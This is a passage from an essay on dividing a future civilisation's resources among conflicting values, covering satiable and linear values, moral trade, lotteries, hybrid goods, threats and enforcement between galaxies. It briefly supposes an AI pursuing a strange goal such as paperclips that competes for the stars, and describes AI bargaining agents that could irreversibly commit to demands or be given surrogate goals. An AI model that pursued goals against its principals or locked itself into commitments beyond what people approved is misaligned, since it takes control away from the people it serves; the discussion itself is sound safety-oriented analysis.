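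In another example, a planner cares mostly about consumers, who want cheap meat, and a tiny bit about animals. When people are poor, the planner allows factory farming. As they get richer, a higher price for meat matters less to them, and eventually the planner's slight concern for animals is enough to justify a law against factory farming. A planner with no concern for animals would never pass that law.

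This example works because the consumers' own want is satiable. If the dominant value is linear in resources, getting richer doesn't make sharing easier. Suppose a planner counts the bliss from each star as one point, and good lives for all living people, which take one star, as ten points. This planner gives up the star whether there are a hundred stars or 10²². But if those lives count for only half a point, the planner keeps the star in both cases, because each star is always worth one point of bliss. A planner who cares this little about living people would need another reason to give up the star, such as doubt that bliss is all that matters, or a need for their cooperation.

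Bostrom and colleagues also require that the satiable value have a little support and no direct opposition, and that it compete with more popular values only over resources. This condition excludes many wants that take few resources to satisfy.

### One galaxy for common-sense utopia

Forethought describes a future society that divides galaxies this way. Most of its people have common-sense ethical views, and a smaller group endorses total utilitarianism. The majority turns the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia, while the utilitarians fill the other accessible galaxies, about 20 billion of them, with as much well-being as they can. The Milky Way has more than a hundred billion stars, and common-sense utopia needs only about ten, based on Bostrom's figure of ten billion people per star.

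The utilitarians could get this much even if they were a small minority, because the majority has little use for distant galaxies and would trade them for something it wanted more. Forethought mentions several other differences that could make such deals possible. One group might need rocky planets at the right distance from a star, while another could use any kind of matter. Some people want benefits soon, for those now alive, and others don't mind waiting. It may also be impossible to know whether aliens have already settled some distant galaxy, so people who dislike risk could leave that galaxy to people who don't.

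Forethought recommends that we aim to give easily satisfied views the small fraction of resources they need, since everyone else loses so little. However, the utilitarians in this example get almost everything they want only because they are the sole resource-hungry party. If some people want the other galaxies for bliss and others want them for knowledge, the living people still get their utopia, but this does not reduce the conflict over the rest.

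### Near and far resources

*Stratified Utopia* extends the idea from galaxies to all resources. It calls everyday values "mundane" and the others "exotic," and argues that, by a happy coincidence, the two need different resources.

| | Mundane values | Exotic values |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of matter | A human-scale amount is enough | More is always better |
| Time | Mostly the near future | All times count equally |
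| Form | Physical bodies and places | Simulated ones are just as good |
| Influence | Ordinary cause and effect | Also distant civilisations whose choices are correlated with ours |

Mundane values would get the nearby resources: the solar system and perhaps some neighbouring galaxies. Exotic values would get the distant galaxies and the far future. The result would be layered like an onion. On Earth, people would still hold ordinary jobs and go to parties at the weekend, but there would be no extreme poverty or factory farming. Farther out, people would live for centuries, and beyond them would be virtual worlds. Farther still, there might be vast numbers of tiny minds in constant euphoria. The outermost layer might contain no minds, only matter arranged in whatever way is best according to the exotic values. Nobody could reach the outer layers for billions of years, but this wouldn't bother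 people who give equal weight to all times.

The essay's numerical example, mentioned earlier, has two kinds of resources. Let *x* be the fraction of the near resources that goes to the exotic side, and *y* the fraction of the far ones. The scores are

mundane = 100(1 − *x*) + (1 − *y*)

exotic = *x* + 100*y*

Each side would score 101 if it got everything and scores 100 under the near-and-far division, which is 0.99 on the satisfaction scale. Their levels add up to 1.98, even though both scores are linear. The earlier proof that linear values can't exceed a total of 1 assumes that all matter is equally useful, but here each side considers the other's share nearly worthless.

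So the result depends on that factor of 100. If each side values its preferred kind of resource *r* times as much as the other kind, this division brings both to a level of *r*/(*r* + 1):

| *r* | Satisfaction level of each side |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.50 |

*Stratified Utopia* argues that very different processes would lead to the same division. In a market, people with mundane values would trade their claims to distant galaxies for guarantees about Earth. An autocrat who held both kinds of values would use each resource for whichever value it served best. Even in a war, each side would spend most of its strength on what it wanted most. The war case is the least convincing. One reader of the essay expects the winner of a war to take everything, and a victor with linear values would have a use for the nearby resources too.

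One could also divide time instead of space. Those with mundane values would get the whole universe for a million years, and then those with exotic values would take over everywhere, including on Earth. The essay rejects this because the first group's descendants would eventually run out of time. People with mundane values may not need more stars, but they want their families and holy places to survive.

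A less attractive part of the proposal is a set of "firewalls" that keep information about the outer layers from reaching the inner ones. The worry is that people who knew what was happening in the outer layers would find it hard to care about ordinary life. But the inhabitants of Earth would have worse lives than people elsewhere, by most standards of welfare, and wouldn't know they could leave. The author suggests moving people to an outer layer when they die, if they would endorse this on reflection. This probably wouldn't satisfy Nozick, who counted ignorance of the alternatives among the ways a real framework of communities falls short.

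### An estimate of about 5%

The author of *Stratified Utopia* thinks this outcome is desirable but unlikely. The argument has four premises, each with a rough probability:

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| Resources go to whichever values care about them most | 75% |
| Mundane and exotic values have comparable influence when the division happens | 50% |
| They still want different resources at that time | 45% |
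| The division lasts | 30% |

The product is about 5%. The author calls this multiplication naive and gives a range of 5 to 10% in a reply to a critic. The critic also objects that the essay starts from an appealing future and works backwards to the arguments for it, and the author accepts this as fair.

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if each one assumes that the earlier premises are true, and it isn't clear that these do. For example, reliable contracts would make resources more likely to go to whoever values them most, and would also make the division more likely to last, so these two premises may well be true or false together. The 5% is also not the chance that living people get their small share. That share doesn't require comparable influence, since a dominant group with some generosity could provide it.

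Two of the essay's worries about influence concern non-human competitors. An AI with a strange goal, such as making paperclips, would increase competition for the stars. Aliens might also take many of the galaxies. A model by Hanson and colleagues estimates that we would meet them after 200 million to two billion years, and that humanity would end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. The essay suggests that this might be too few to satisfy mundane values, which seems very unlikely if one star can support everyone alive. Aliens would be a much bigger problem for the bliss value, which could lose more than 99% of the resources otherwise available for it.

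### Values that object to what others do

Some people care about what happens in galaxies they will never visit. Carlsmith, in *Being nicer than Clippy*, calls a preference "meddling" if it concerns what other people do with what is properly theirs. A person who can't stand the neighbours' religion has a meddling preference, and so does a utilitarian who is upset that the neighbours watch bad television instead of enjoying Mozart.

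Such a value may need no matter of its own, but satisfying it may still keep a lot of matter from being used for other values. Suppose someone ranks worlds by how little of the universe contains happiness machines. If the bliss value fills a fraction *b* of the universe with them, this person's satisfaction level is 1 − *b*. The two levels add up to 1, just as they would if the objector wanted to fill the same galaxies with libraries. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that some views focused on suffering, like the environmentalist ones mentioned earlier, would object to widespread settlement no matter who got which galaxies.

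The critic of *Stratified Utopia* illustrates this objection with two people. One thinks nature is full of suffering, and the other thinks living in an environment managed entirely by AI would be a kind of torture. The critic says they can't compromise because each regards the other's utopia as worse than nothing. The author replies that people who hate the suffering in nature usually care about the total amount of it, so they would care far more about distant galaxies than about Earth. The author has no good answer for someone who cares only whether there is any suffering on Earth, but thinks such values are rare.

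The reply is partly right. A person who wants to minimise total suffering could accept a wild Earth if nobody spread wild animals to billions of other planets. A nature lover attached to Earth's own forests could also accept this deal. The deal fails if the nature lover wants forests everywhere, or if the other person finds even one planet of animal suffering intolerable.

A liberal might answer that people should mind their own business. Carlsmith imagines a group of kind, law-abiding humans whose main hobby is making paperclips. They work hard, never cheat anyone, and gradually come to own most of the future's resources, while everybody else keeps a secure backyard that is enormous by today's standards. Carlsmith thinks that turning nearly all the galaxies into paperclips would be a catastrophic waste. But he thinks that, for everybody else, it would be much more like losing a race to settle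 an empty territory than like being killed and having their land stolen.

This is a good reason not to attack the paperclip makers, but it doesn't make the future a utopia by the standards of people who wanted the galaxies to contain joy and understanding. Liberal tolerance requires them to put up with the result, and their satisfaction stays low.

Tolerance also has limits. Carlsmith points out that nobody may torture children in their own living room, and the same should apply to torturing digital minds on a home computer. So some rules must govern what people do in their own galaxies, and people with different values will disagree about them. Forethought warns that a majority could ban things that matter enormously to a minority. For instance, 60% of voters might find happiness machines slightly creepy and outlaw them everywhere, and people who value bliss would lose nearly all of what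 they care about.

Still, an objection is easy to satisfy if few people want the thing it is about. A universal ban on torture would hardly limit the pursuit of bliss, since torture produces none. Technology can remove other conflicts. Bostrom and colleagues observe that meat substitutes could give consumers the taste they want without harming animals. But such substitutes would not satisfy someone who wants real lions to hunt real antelopes.

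### Holy sites and status

*Stratified Utopia* proposes a "Nothing-To-Mourn Principle": nobody who looks at the best future should have to mourn the loss of something. It concedes that disputed holy sites, such as the Temple Mount, violate this principle. A perfect copy on a new planet would be useless to both groups, because each cares about the original place.

Offering the losing side a galaxy wouldn't help much, since people with satiable values have little use for galaxies. The two sides could divide the site or take turns, but that might give each much less than half of what it wants. The dispute needn't stop anyone else from getting their utopia, but it could matter more to the believers than anything else.

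Earth as a whole raises a milder form of the same problem. A reader of the essay asks whether people who wanted to live forever or have mechanical bodies would have to leave. The author considers this a plausible bargain, unless their traditional neighbours didn't mind them staying. Someone who wants both to live for a million years and to stay in Kyoto might not accept it.

Status is different because it depends on what other people have. If two people each want to be the richer of the two, at most one can succeed, however much matter there is. Competing for status might also turn satiable people into resource-hungry ones. Forethought imagines someone who wants more galaxy-sized art installations than a rival has. If the rival wants the same, neither will ever have enough.

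*Stratified Utopia* gives two reasons why competition for status may not matter much. First, people today show off with expensive things rather than large quantities of matter. A house on Earth could be a better status symbol than a remote galaxy because such houses would be scarcer. Second, a race for galaxies uses up a lot of both rivals' resources without changing who is ahead, so they have a reason to agree not to race.

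The first reply may not solve the problem, because if rich people compete for land on Earth, they compete for something mundane values need. The second is better, though the author admits that the race could still happen in a war or an uncoordinated market. An agreement also can't put everyone in first place. Perhaps the most we can hope for is that people care about different contests, such as playing chess or growing roses, and take pride in those.

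### Whether modest wants stay modest

*Stratified Utopia* tests whether a want is satiable by imagining the discovery that the universe is ten times larger than previously thought. Its author's desire for weekend parties produces no great joy at this news, and would produce no great sadness if the universe turned out to be a tenth of the size, which suggests that the desire is satiable. But the paper also doubts the test, because we think about parties concretely and about the universe abstractly. People might react differently if someone actually offered them a galaxy.

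Forethought gives a reason to expect they would. Most people have some wants that level off quickly and others that level off slowly or not at all. They satisfy the first kind while they are poor. Once they are rich enough, another dollar does more for the second kind, so they spend nearly all further wealth on those wants, even if they are weak.

Suppose a woman's satisfaction is ln(*a*) + *b*/1,000,000, where *a* is the number of dollars she spends on her own comfort and *b* the number she spends on some linear project. An extra dollar adds 1/*a* to her satisfaction if she spends it on comfort and a millionth if she spends it on the project. She should therefore spend her first million on comfort and the rest on the project, which would get half her money if she has two million dollars and 99.9% if she has a billion.

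The project can also be self-interested. Forethought suggests that someone might want an ever-growing number of blissful copies of themselves, shrines to their own image, or galaxies to keep as collector's items.

Today's billionaires own around $16 trillion, by Forethought's figures. A 5% real return would give them $800 billion a year, and they donate about $50 billion, or 6% of that income. Forethought takes this as weak evidence that even vastly greater wealth wouldn't greatly increase the fraction people spend on altruistic ends. It is weaker evidence about linear wants in general, because we don't know what the other 94% is for. Billionaires might reinvest it for security, for status or to give more away later. They also can't yet buy most of the things that might make a person want a galaxy.

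The timing of a bargain can therefore matter a great deal. Forethought makes this point about the Nash rule, which picks the division with the highest product of gains. Suppose a man gets 0.9 of his satisfaction from a good life, which requires almost no matter, and the remaining 0.1 in proportion to his share of the universe. Suppose also that he bargains with the bliss value.

- If neither side has anything yet, the Nash rule gives him the good life and almost nothing else. The gains are then 0.9 for him and nearly 1 for bliss, with a product of about 0.9. An even split would give 0.95 × 0.5, which is only about 0.48.
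- If he already has the good life before they bargain, only the last 0.1 of his satisfaction is at stake. The Nash rule now splits the universe evenly. He rises from 0.9 to 0.95, and bliss falls to 0.5.

The man's values are the same in both cases, but he is harder to bargain with once his basic wants are secure. This is an argument for making the deal early, before everybody is rich.

But people who settle the matter early may regret it. Forethought thinks that reflection with the help of superintelligent AI could plausibly make people much more likely to adopt linear views. *Stratified Utopia* mentions some ways this could happen. A person who takes fundamental physics seriously may stop thinking of "here" and "now" as special. Someone who spends years talking with AIs may start to care about digital minds. Even without a change in values, a person might tell an AI to make as much money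 as possible, and the AI would then have a use for every galaxy.

Many people may refuse to reflect on their values in ways that could change them. Forethought suspects that most of us would regard our ideally reflective selves as alien and ignore their advice. *Stratified Utopia* similarly predicts that people who want to protect their families will resist any process that would weaken that desire. Those who refuse can still have a near-utopia by the standards they actually hold. This will be less comforting to anyone who believes that our considered values are the ones that matter, since the people in the Milky Way might have wanted much more if they had thought about it for longer.

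### Whether the larger party would keep its word

Under Shulman and Bostrom's policy C, one side controls 9,999 times as many resources as the other. For a linear value, the remaining 0.01% is still worth having. Shulman and Bostrom consider it harder to achieve an arrangement that reliably prevents either party from "trampling the other ex post" (after the deal is done) than to describe a future that is good for both sides.

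The other side would at least have little reason to seize the human share, since taking all of it would raise that side's satisfaction by only 0.01 percentage points. A war that used up more than 0.01% of its resources wouldn't be worth fighting. *Stratified Utopia* adds that it may be much easier to defend a star system than to conquer one. But if attack is easier, an army with a 9,999-to-1 advantage might win while using up very few resources.

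Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to preserve the arrangement and would pass this wish on to the minds they design. They compare this to how people already protect minorities with expensive needs, including the elderly, white rhinos and the British royal family.

Building people who are guaranteed to agree with you does seem a bit suspicious. We would object to parents who genetically engineered their children to be loyal. Shulman and Bostrom reply that a child has a natural starting point that parents can leave alone, whereas programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences. They also think that respect for humans could be a minor part of such a mind's character and needn't cause it any inner conflict. They don't claim that these replies settle the matter.

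The majority would also have to stay a majority. Digital minds could copy themselves quickly, so a small faction that wanted the human share could soon outvote everyone else. Shulman and Bostrom point out that we would need new rules even for humans if people could produce a baby every few minutes. Parents might have to set aside money for each child in advance, or a person and all their copies might have to share one vote.

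Over long periods, competition could undermine the deal even if everyone who signed it was sincere. *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* observes that groups who value expansion into space will expand more. It concludes that this kind of selection has much more room to operate within a civilisation than between civilisations, unless the civilisation's values become fixed early. After a billion years, the people at the frontier might therefore be descended from those most eager to expand, and they may not feel bound by a promise about the Milky Way.

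Distance offers some protection. If the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating, galaxies that aren't bound together by gravity will eventually lose contact with each other. After a few hundred billion years, nobody in a distant galaxy could attack the Milky Way. The lasting threat would come from our own neighbourhood, the Local Group, which includes Andromeda and around a hundred other known galaxies, most of them very small. So the people in common-sense utopia would be wise to ask for the whole Local Group, even though they need only a few stars. The other side would give up about one galaxy in 200 million.

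## Bargains among values that each want everything

Once the people now alive have their star, supporters of the bliss value and the knowledge value still have to decide how to use the rest of the universe. An even split gives each value a score of 0.5. The supporters might do better with a cleverer deal, and people with conflicting moral views already make such deals on a small scale.

### Moral trade

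In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) imagines two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian because she wants fewer animals to suffer. Paul gives a tenth of his income to charities that help people in poor countries, but he eats meat because it's a bit more convenient and he doesn't think animals matter morally. They agree that Paul will give up meat and Victoria will give 1% of her income to fight poverty. Either can end the deal at any time.

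Paul wouldn't have given up meat for the animals' sake, but he did it because Victoria agreed to give several hundred dollars a year to the poor in return. Victoria has roughly doubled her effect on animal suffering at a modest cost. Both think the deal has made the world better.

Ord defines moral trade as trade that is possible because the parties have different moral views. If two charities swap a car for a website redesign, both may do more good, but this isn't moral trade because it depends only on their different needs. A deal also has to be better, by both sides' standards, than the *default*, which is whatever they would do without it.

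Even people with opposite views on an issue can trade. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. These donations would roughly cancel out, so the two agree to give the money to Oxfam instead. The deal can work even if each is biased. If Rebecca thinks her side's campaigners are twice as effective, she would value the original plan as much as a single $500 donation to gun rights. She should still prefer $2,000 for Oxfam if she thinks a dollar there does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for gun rights.

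Ord considers the objection that a trade is guaranteed to be an improvement only by the traders' own standards, so it could make things worse by everyone else's, or according to the correct moral view if there is one. He also considers the objection that trade could encourage bad behaviour, since a man who doesn't care about animals might start eating meat hoping that somebody will pay him to stop. Ord replies that many trades will also please outsiders, that our moral views probably cluster near the truth, and that people would stop offering trades that backfired. The last reply seems hasty, because an offer can be worthwhile for the person who makes it even if a general practice of making such offers encourages more people to eat meat.

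Trust is a bigger practical problem. Victoria needs to know that Paul isn't secretly eating bacon, but they could handle that by each depositing money they would forfeit for cheating. She also needs to know that he wouldn't have become a vegetarian anyway, which no contract can establish and Paul himself may not know.

Pelc (2025), in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, ran survey experiments with about 4,300 Americans before the 2024 election. Large majorities were open to trades over party politics, and smaller majorities to trades over abortion. People with stronger views were less willing. Their main practical worry was whether the other side would keep its word, followed by discomfort with treating beliefs as goods for sale. People who accept a trade in a survey may not accept one in practice. Ord describes a website, Repledge, that would have let Democrats and Republicans cancel out their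 donations and send the money to charity, but it closed before it could make any trades.

Pelc also points out that in ordinary trade, someone who loves blueberries is glad that other people prefer raspberries, because that leaves more blueberries. But a vegetarian would much rather everyone were vegetarian, so moral traders regard even an excellent deal as second best to changing the other side's mind.

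Victoria and Paul's deal works because each can give up something they consider minor. Someone who holds the bliss value has little of that kind to offer, since they can use every galaxy and value each additional one about as much as the one before.

### Fighting, splitting and drawing lots

Tomasik's example of deep ecologists and animal welfarists shows where the gains from compromise come from. The two sides are equally strong and compete for control of the future. If they fight, each has an even chance of scoring 100 or 0, so each expects 50.

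Suppose the welfarists offer to remove only 60% of the suffering wild animals, choosing the ones the ecologists care about least, such as insects that no large animal depends on. They also offer to keep some of every species and to build lifelike robots for people who mainly want the spectacle. Tomasik supposes that the ecologists might consider this about 60% as good as complete victory. Each side would then get 60% of what it wants for certain, instead of an expected 50%.

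On a graph with one side's score on each axis, the expected results of a fight lie on the straight line between the two outright victories, at a point determined by each side's odds of winning. The Pareto frontier bulges outward beyond this line because each side can secure what it cares about most before it starts on things that matter less. Some compromise is therefore better for both sides than the fight.

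For two linear values that need exactly the same matter, the frontier is the straight line. If bliss has probability *p* of getting all the matter, its expected satisfaction is *p*, the same as it would get from a guaranteed share of *p*. Tomasik concedes in a footnote that, strictly speaking, such values gain nothing from compromise.

Both sides do gain from a bargain if war would destroy a fraction *d* of the matter. The expected share from fighting is then *p*(1 − *d*) for bliss and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) for knowledge, which add up to 1 − *d*. A peaceful division saves *d*, which they can share. If the sides are evenly matched and war would destroy a tenth of the matter, each can expect 0.45 from fighting and get 0.5 from an even split. The bargain avoids the loss from war, but it gives them no more than a plain split of the matter.

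They could also agree to hold a peaceful lottery for the whole universe. The table shows how two value systems with the same curve would fare under an even split and a fair lottery.

| Satisfaction from share *s* | Each side's level with an even split | Each side's expected level with a lottery |
|---|---|---|
| √*s* | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| *s* | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| *s*² | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Values with diminishing returns prefer the split, linear values are indifferent, and values that grow with the square of matter prefer the lottery.

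If the curves differ, the two sides can trade risk. Suppose one side values bliss in proportion to its share of the universe's matter, and the other side's value grows with the square of its share. An even split gives them 0.5 and 0.25. A lottery for everything that the bliss side wins 60% of the time gives them expected values of 0.6 and 0.4, so both should prefer the lottery. If the other side's value grows with the square root of its share instead, the bliss side can insure it against losing. To the square-root side, an even chance of everything is worth 0.5, the same as a guaranteed quarter of the matter. The bliss side could offer it 36%, which is worth 0.6 to it, and keep 64%, which is more than the 50% the bliss side would expect from the even lottery.

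Ord finds another use for lotteries when two people each have a project that would go much better with both working on it. Suppose working alone on their own project is worth 1 to each person, working together on it is worth 3, and helping with the other's project is worth 0.9. Each would slightly prefer working alone to helping the other, but tossing a coin to choose a shared project has an expected value of 1.95 for each. Ord expects that they could usually do better still by choosing one project outright and having its owner redirect some donations to the other person's favourite charity.

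A lottery for the universe is hard to call a utopia for everyone, though, because it gives both sides a fair chance beforehand but leaves the loser with nothing. The loser would also have a strong reason to back out.

### When one use serves two values

Peace and lotteries can't get both bliss and knowledge above 0.5. A hybrid good might, since the same matter would count for both. Forethought suggests that people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom could create a society whose members are both very blissful and very wise. In the running example, the hybrid could be a civilisation of ecstatic scientists.

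Suppose each unit of matter in this civilisation produces a fraction *h* of the bliss that the best bliss machine could get from it, and the same fraction *h* of the knowledge that the best research machine could get. If the scientists use all the matter, both values reach level *h*. An even split gives each 0.5. So the hybrid is better for both exactly when

*h* > 1/2

If *h* is 0.6, both rise from 0.5 to 0.6. If it is 0.4, they should build separate machines.

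The same condition holds if one side starts with more. Let *m* be the fraction of matter they use for the hybrid, and let them divide the remaining 1 − *m* in any way they like. Each value gets *mh* from the hybrid, so their levels add up to

2*mh* + (1 − *m*) = 1 + *m*(2*h* − 1)

Suppose the side that values bliss starts with 70% of the matter, the side that values knowledge starts with 30%, and *h* is 0.6. The bliss side wouldn't agree to use all the matter for scientists, because that would lower bliss from 0.7 to 0.6. But the two sides could use 60% of the matter for scientists and 40% for pure bliss. Bliss then reaches 0.76 and knowledge 0.36, so each gains 0.06.

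A hybrid can also help if it serves one value much better than the other. If it gives bliss a fraction *h*₁ of its maximum and knowledge a fraction *h*₂, it raises the total whenever *h*₁ + *h*₂ is above 1. In Tomasik's example, the paperclip side is twice as strong as the staple side, so it would normally get two thirds of the matter. Then someone invents a staple with room for paperclips inside it, and the staple side offers to fill its staples with paperclips if it gets more than a third of the matter. If the filling gives the paperclip side 30% of what it could have made from the same matter, and the staple side gets 40% of the matter, staples rise from 0.33 to 0.40 of their maximum and paperclips from 0.67 to 0.72.

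Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) points out that even a nearly perfect hybrid can at most double what two equal linear values get from splitting resources, since each can only go from 0.5 to 1. A hundredfold gain would require a single good that was close to ideal for a hundred values.

### Why overlap is probably small

Forethought doubts that there are many good hybrids of linear values. If the most efficient ways to produce bliss and knowledge are both very specific, a compromise between the two designs is likely to be poor at both. The best machine for producing bliss might not need memory or curiosity, and adding them would take up matter that could have produced more bliss. Similarly, a machine built for research has no obvious need to feel bliss.

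The later essay on moral public goods gives a little more reason for hope. It describes one person who cares about pleasure and another who cares about freedom, each with a galaxy. The first might make her galaxy much freer while losing little pleasure, and the second might do the reverse. If a change to the bliss machines kept 95% of their bliss and achieved 40% of the possible knowledge, the sum would be 1.35, and both sides could gain a good deal. The size of the gain depends heavily on how quickly value falls as a design moves away from the ideal, and nobody knows this for minds that don't exist yet.

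Forethought suggests that people with similar values may find it harder to share than people with different values. For example, Annie and Bob both want to fill the world with temples, but they worship different gods, and no act of worship honours both. Claudia cares mostly about the environment, so either of them could perhaps build temples in her forests.

The same could happen to two hedonists who agree that only bliss matters but disagree about what bliss is. Their ideal futures might look identical to an outsider, yet each could think the other's galaxies contained almost nothing of value. Similarity helps if the two sides themselves consider their disagreement mild enough, as two denominations of one religion may when they are willing to share a church.

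### Other differences to trade on

People with different linear values can also both gain if they want different kinds of matter, just as they can by dividing resources into near and far. In another of Tomasik's examples, paperclip makers need planets with iron and carbon, while people who want flourishing minds need stars to power their computers, so one side could take the planets and the other the stars. But people who want bliss and people who want knowledge might both need computers, and then both would want the stars.

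Differences in patience help too. Suppose half the matter is usable early and half late. An impatient value counts late matter half as much as early matter, while a patient value counts both equally. Splitting everything evenly gives each value 50% of what it would get from having all the matter. If the impatient value instead gets 80% of the early matter and none of the late, and the patient value gets the rest, their scores rise to about 53% and 60%.

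A party with cautious values could also let a bolder one take the galaxies that aliens may have settled. Two parties with linear values can't make this trade, because both count only the expected number of galaxies. If neither cares where or when its matter is used, they have few of the usual reasons to trade.

People also trade because they have different beliefs, as when one investor expects a share price to rise and another expects it to fall. Forethought thinks superintelligent advice might make such differences rarer.

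### A second choice that everyone shares

So far each party has cared about only one thing. Forethought's essay on moral public goods considers people who also care a little about something they have in common. In its example, a million people each own a galaxy, and each would most like to fill it with simulations of themselves. They have almost no interest in simulations of anyone else, but they all value civilisations of happy, flourishing people a thousandth as much as their own simulations.

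Without an agreement, each person fills one galaxy with themselves. If they all agree to create happy civilisations instead, each person gets a million galaxies of something they value a thousandth as much per galaxy, which is a thousandfold gain.

The agreement looks less impressive on the satisfaction scale. Each person's ideal is a million galaxies of their own simulations. The agreement is a thousandfold improvement, but it raises each person only from a millionth of that ideal to a thousandth. In the terms used for hybrids, a good that gives each of *n* equal values a fraction *h* of its maximum is better than an even split when *h* is above 1/*n*. For a million people, *h* only has to exceed one millionth, but they all have a mostly-great future only if *h* is at least 0.5.

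The agreement is also hard to keep. Each person would most like to keep simulating themselves while everyone else builds happy civilisations. A contract that takes effect only if everybody signs removes this temptation, but one stubborn person can block it. If it takes effect when 90% sign, each person has a reason to leave the contributing to others. People could also alter their own minds so that they no longer cared about happy civilisations, which would excuse them from contributing.

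Forethought tentatively favours an old solution, a government that taxes people and spends the money on what they vote for. One drawback is that some people will pay for things they don't value at all. This solution may also do little good if people spend a fixed fraction of their wealth on shared causes, as they do now, regardless of how much those causes would achieve.

### Shares that follow power

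Each side's share depends on what it could get without a deal, because nobody will agree to less than they expect from fighting. Tomasik accepts that compromises therefore reward power, regardless of how many people or moral arguments a side has behind it. In his example, the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning a fight and the welfarists have 20%. Under the Nash rule, the ecologists get about 88 and the welfarists about 34. On the same frontier, evenly matched sides would each get a little over 60.

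The welfarists in this example still gain 14 points from the deal. When both values are purely linear, the weaker side may gain nothing. If the side that values knowledge has a 20% chance of winning, fighting wastes no resources, and no hybrid is available, its expected value is 0.2 with or without an agreement.

Bargaining can also fail because the sides disagree about their chances. Suppose one side wants all the matter used for bliss, the other wants it all used for knowledge, and each believes it has a 60% chance of winning a war. If war would destroy nothing, each side demands at least 60% of the matter, and no division can satisfy both. They can reach a deal only if they expect war to destroy at least a sixth of the matter, which lowers each side's minimum demand to half. Each side is also tempted to exaggerate its strength, because a side that seems more likely to win can demand more.

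A growing movement may prefer to wait before it bargains. Tomasik thinks concern for wild animals could become much more influential, so he wouldn't want to settle early for too little. He compares waiting to a start-up turning down a buyer, but notes that Groupon refused $5.75 billion from Google in 2010 and was worth less than that two years later.

If a few people control everything, most value systems have no one to bargain for them and get whatever those few choose to give. Dividing power widely brings more values into the bargain, but they can still be outvoted, as in the earlier case of a majority that bans happiness machines. Forethought compares such a ban to present-day laws against psychedelics, drugs that most people don't want anyway but some value highly.

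Trading votes could help a minority that cares intensely about one issue. Ord notes that a senator who holds the balance of power often supports several government bills in return for one policy. Such trades only work if the majority needs the minority's votes for something. They may also be unpopular, because telling Pelc's respondents about vote trading in Congress made them less willing to trade their own votes.

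### Threats

An agreement can improve on the default for both sides and still be a disaster if one side has deliberately made the default worse. In an example from Forethought, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice could threaten to mistreat a great many animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. If he refuses, she may carry out the threat. If he gives in, she spends the resources on things he considers worthless. Either way, Bob would probably think the world would have been better if Alice had never existed.

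Threats matter even if people rarely carry them out. Suppose 1% of all resources go to making what people with different values hate most. If bad things count as much as good ones, the future loses two percentage points of its value, one for the missing good and one for the added bad. If bad things count a hundred times as much, the 1% outweighs everything good in the other 99%.

Forethought worries that people with good values might be the least willing to threaten others, and so lose resources to less scrupulous people. Banning threats is an obvious remedy, but existing laws don't forbid every threat that would destroy value, and it may be very hard to distinguish an unwelcome threat like Alice's from ordinary hard bargaining, such as a union threatening to strike.

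Some researchers want to make threats less harmful instead, by giving an AI that bargains for someone an extra goal that the person doesn't share. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed these *surrogate goals* in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named them in a blog post the following year. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that cares about preventing money from being burned. Other parties would then threaten to burn money instead of threatening what the agent's owner cares about.

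The agent has to give in as often as it would have before, or the threatener will go back to the original threat. So a surrogate goal reduces the harm from threats that are carried out, but the agent can still lose resources by giving in.

In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni describes a second method. Two sides bargain as usual but agree that if bargaining breaks down, they will simulate a war instead of fighting one, and the loser will accept the result. Like surrogate goals, this method doesn't require the two sides to agree on what is fair.

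DiGiovanni also explains why people might not use these methods. If a failed negotiation is no longer dangerous, each side may be tempted to demand more. The parties may insist on different methods, which recreates the problem the methods were meant to solve. Somebody could also rule the methods out by accident. A developer might forbid an AI from ever changing its goals without human approval, and then a war might leave no humans to ask. Two AIs might each commit irreversibly to demanding 60% of a resource before either learned of the other's commitment.

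### Keeping promises between galaxies

On Earth, courts can enforce an agreement, and Forethought expects superintelligence to make contracts far more reliable. But a court can't do much about a breach in a distant galaxy, because the news would take millions of years to arrive.

Tomasik imagines a congress for the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies about 110 million light years across. Representatives from its edge would travel 55 million years as radio signals to reach the centre, and their decisions would take as long to get back. Ignoring the expansion of space, a trillion years would allow around 10,000 such rounds. If the congress sent inspectors to a distant galaxy, the locals could destroy them. *MAD with Aliens?* (2013) similarly concludes that civilisations around different stars could do little to check each other's statements without a visit. Distances far shorter than those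 between galaxies are already a problem. Jacob Haqq-Misra, who studies how to govern space, tells Universe Today's *The Outer Space Treaty was Signed in 1967* that enforcement will become extremely difficult over interstellar distances.

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) gives an example of how a trade could go wrong. Earl, on Earth, agrees to produce bliss for Andy, who lives in the Andromeda galaxy. In return, Andy agrees to run copies of Earl. From a distance, a computer full of Earls may look like a computer full of bliss, so Earl can't easily tell whether Andy is cheating. Even if he finds out, the news will be two million years old, and he will have been producing bliss for Andy the whole time.

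A plain split is easier to enforce than a trade like this, because each side only has to stay out of the other's galaxies. In a hybrid, each side has to keep using its own matter partly for the other's benefit, so the deals that could raise bliss and knowledge above 0.5 are also the most exposed to cheating.

Tomasik mainly suggests settling everything before anyone leaves. The parties could assign regions in advance, or they could agree on one mixture of values and send it everywhere, so that nobody gains by grabbing extra territory. Each galaxy could also have supporters of every side, who would monitor each other. But one side's supporters might wipe out the others in some galaxy, and perhaps no one outside could tell. Tomasik also doubts that minds that keep learning for billions of years will still want what their ancestors agreed to.

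Forethought proposes a stricter version in which every departing probe carries a superintelligent AI, the "nightwatchman", that would enforce a short list of rules wherever the probe settles. The rules would protect property and forbid anything that could destroy the universe or cause suffering on an enormous scale. People in different galaxies could also ask their local nightwatchmen to enforce a contract, so Earl wouldn't have to rely on Andy's promise.

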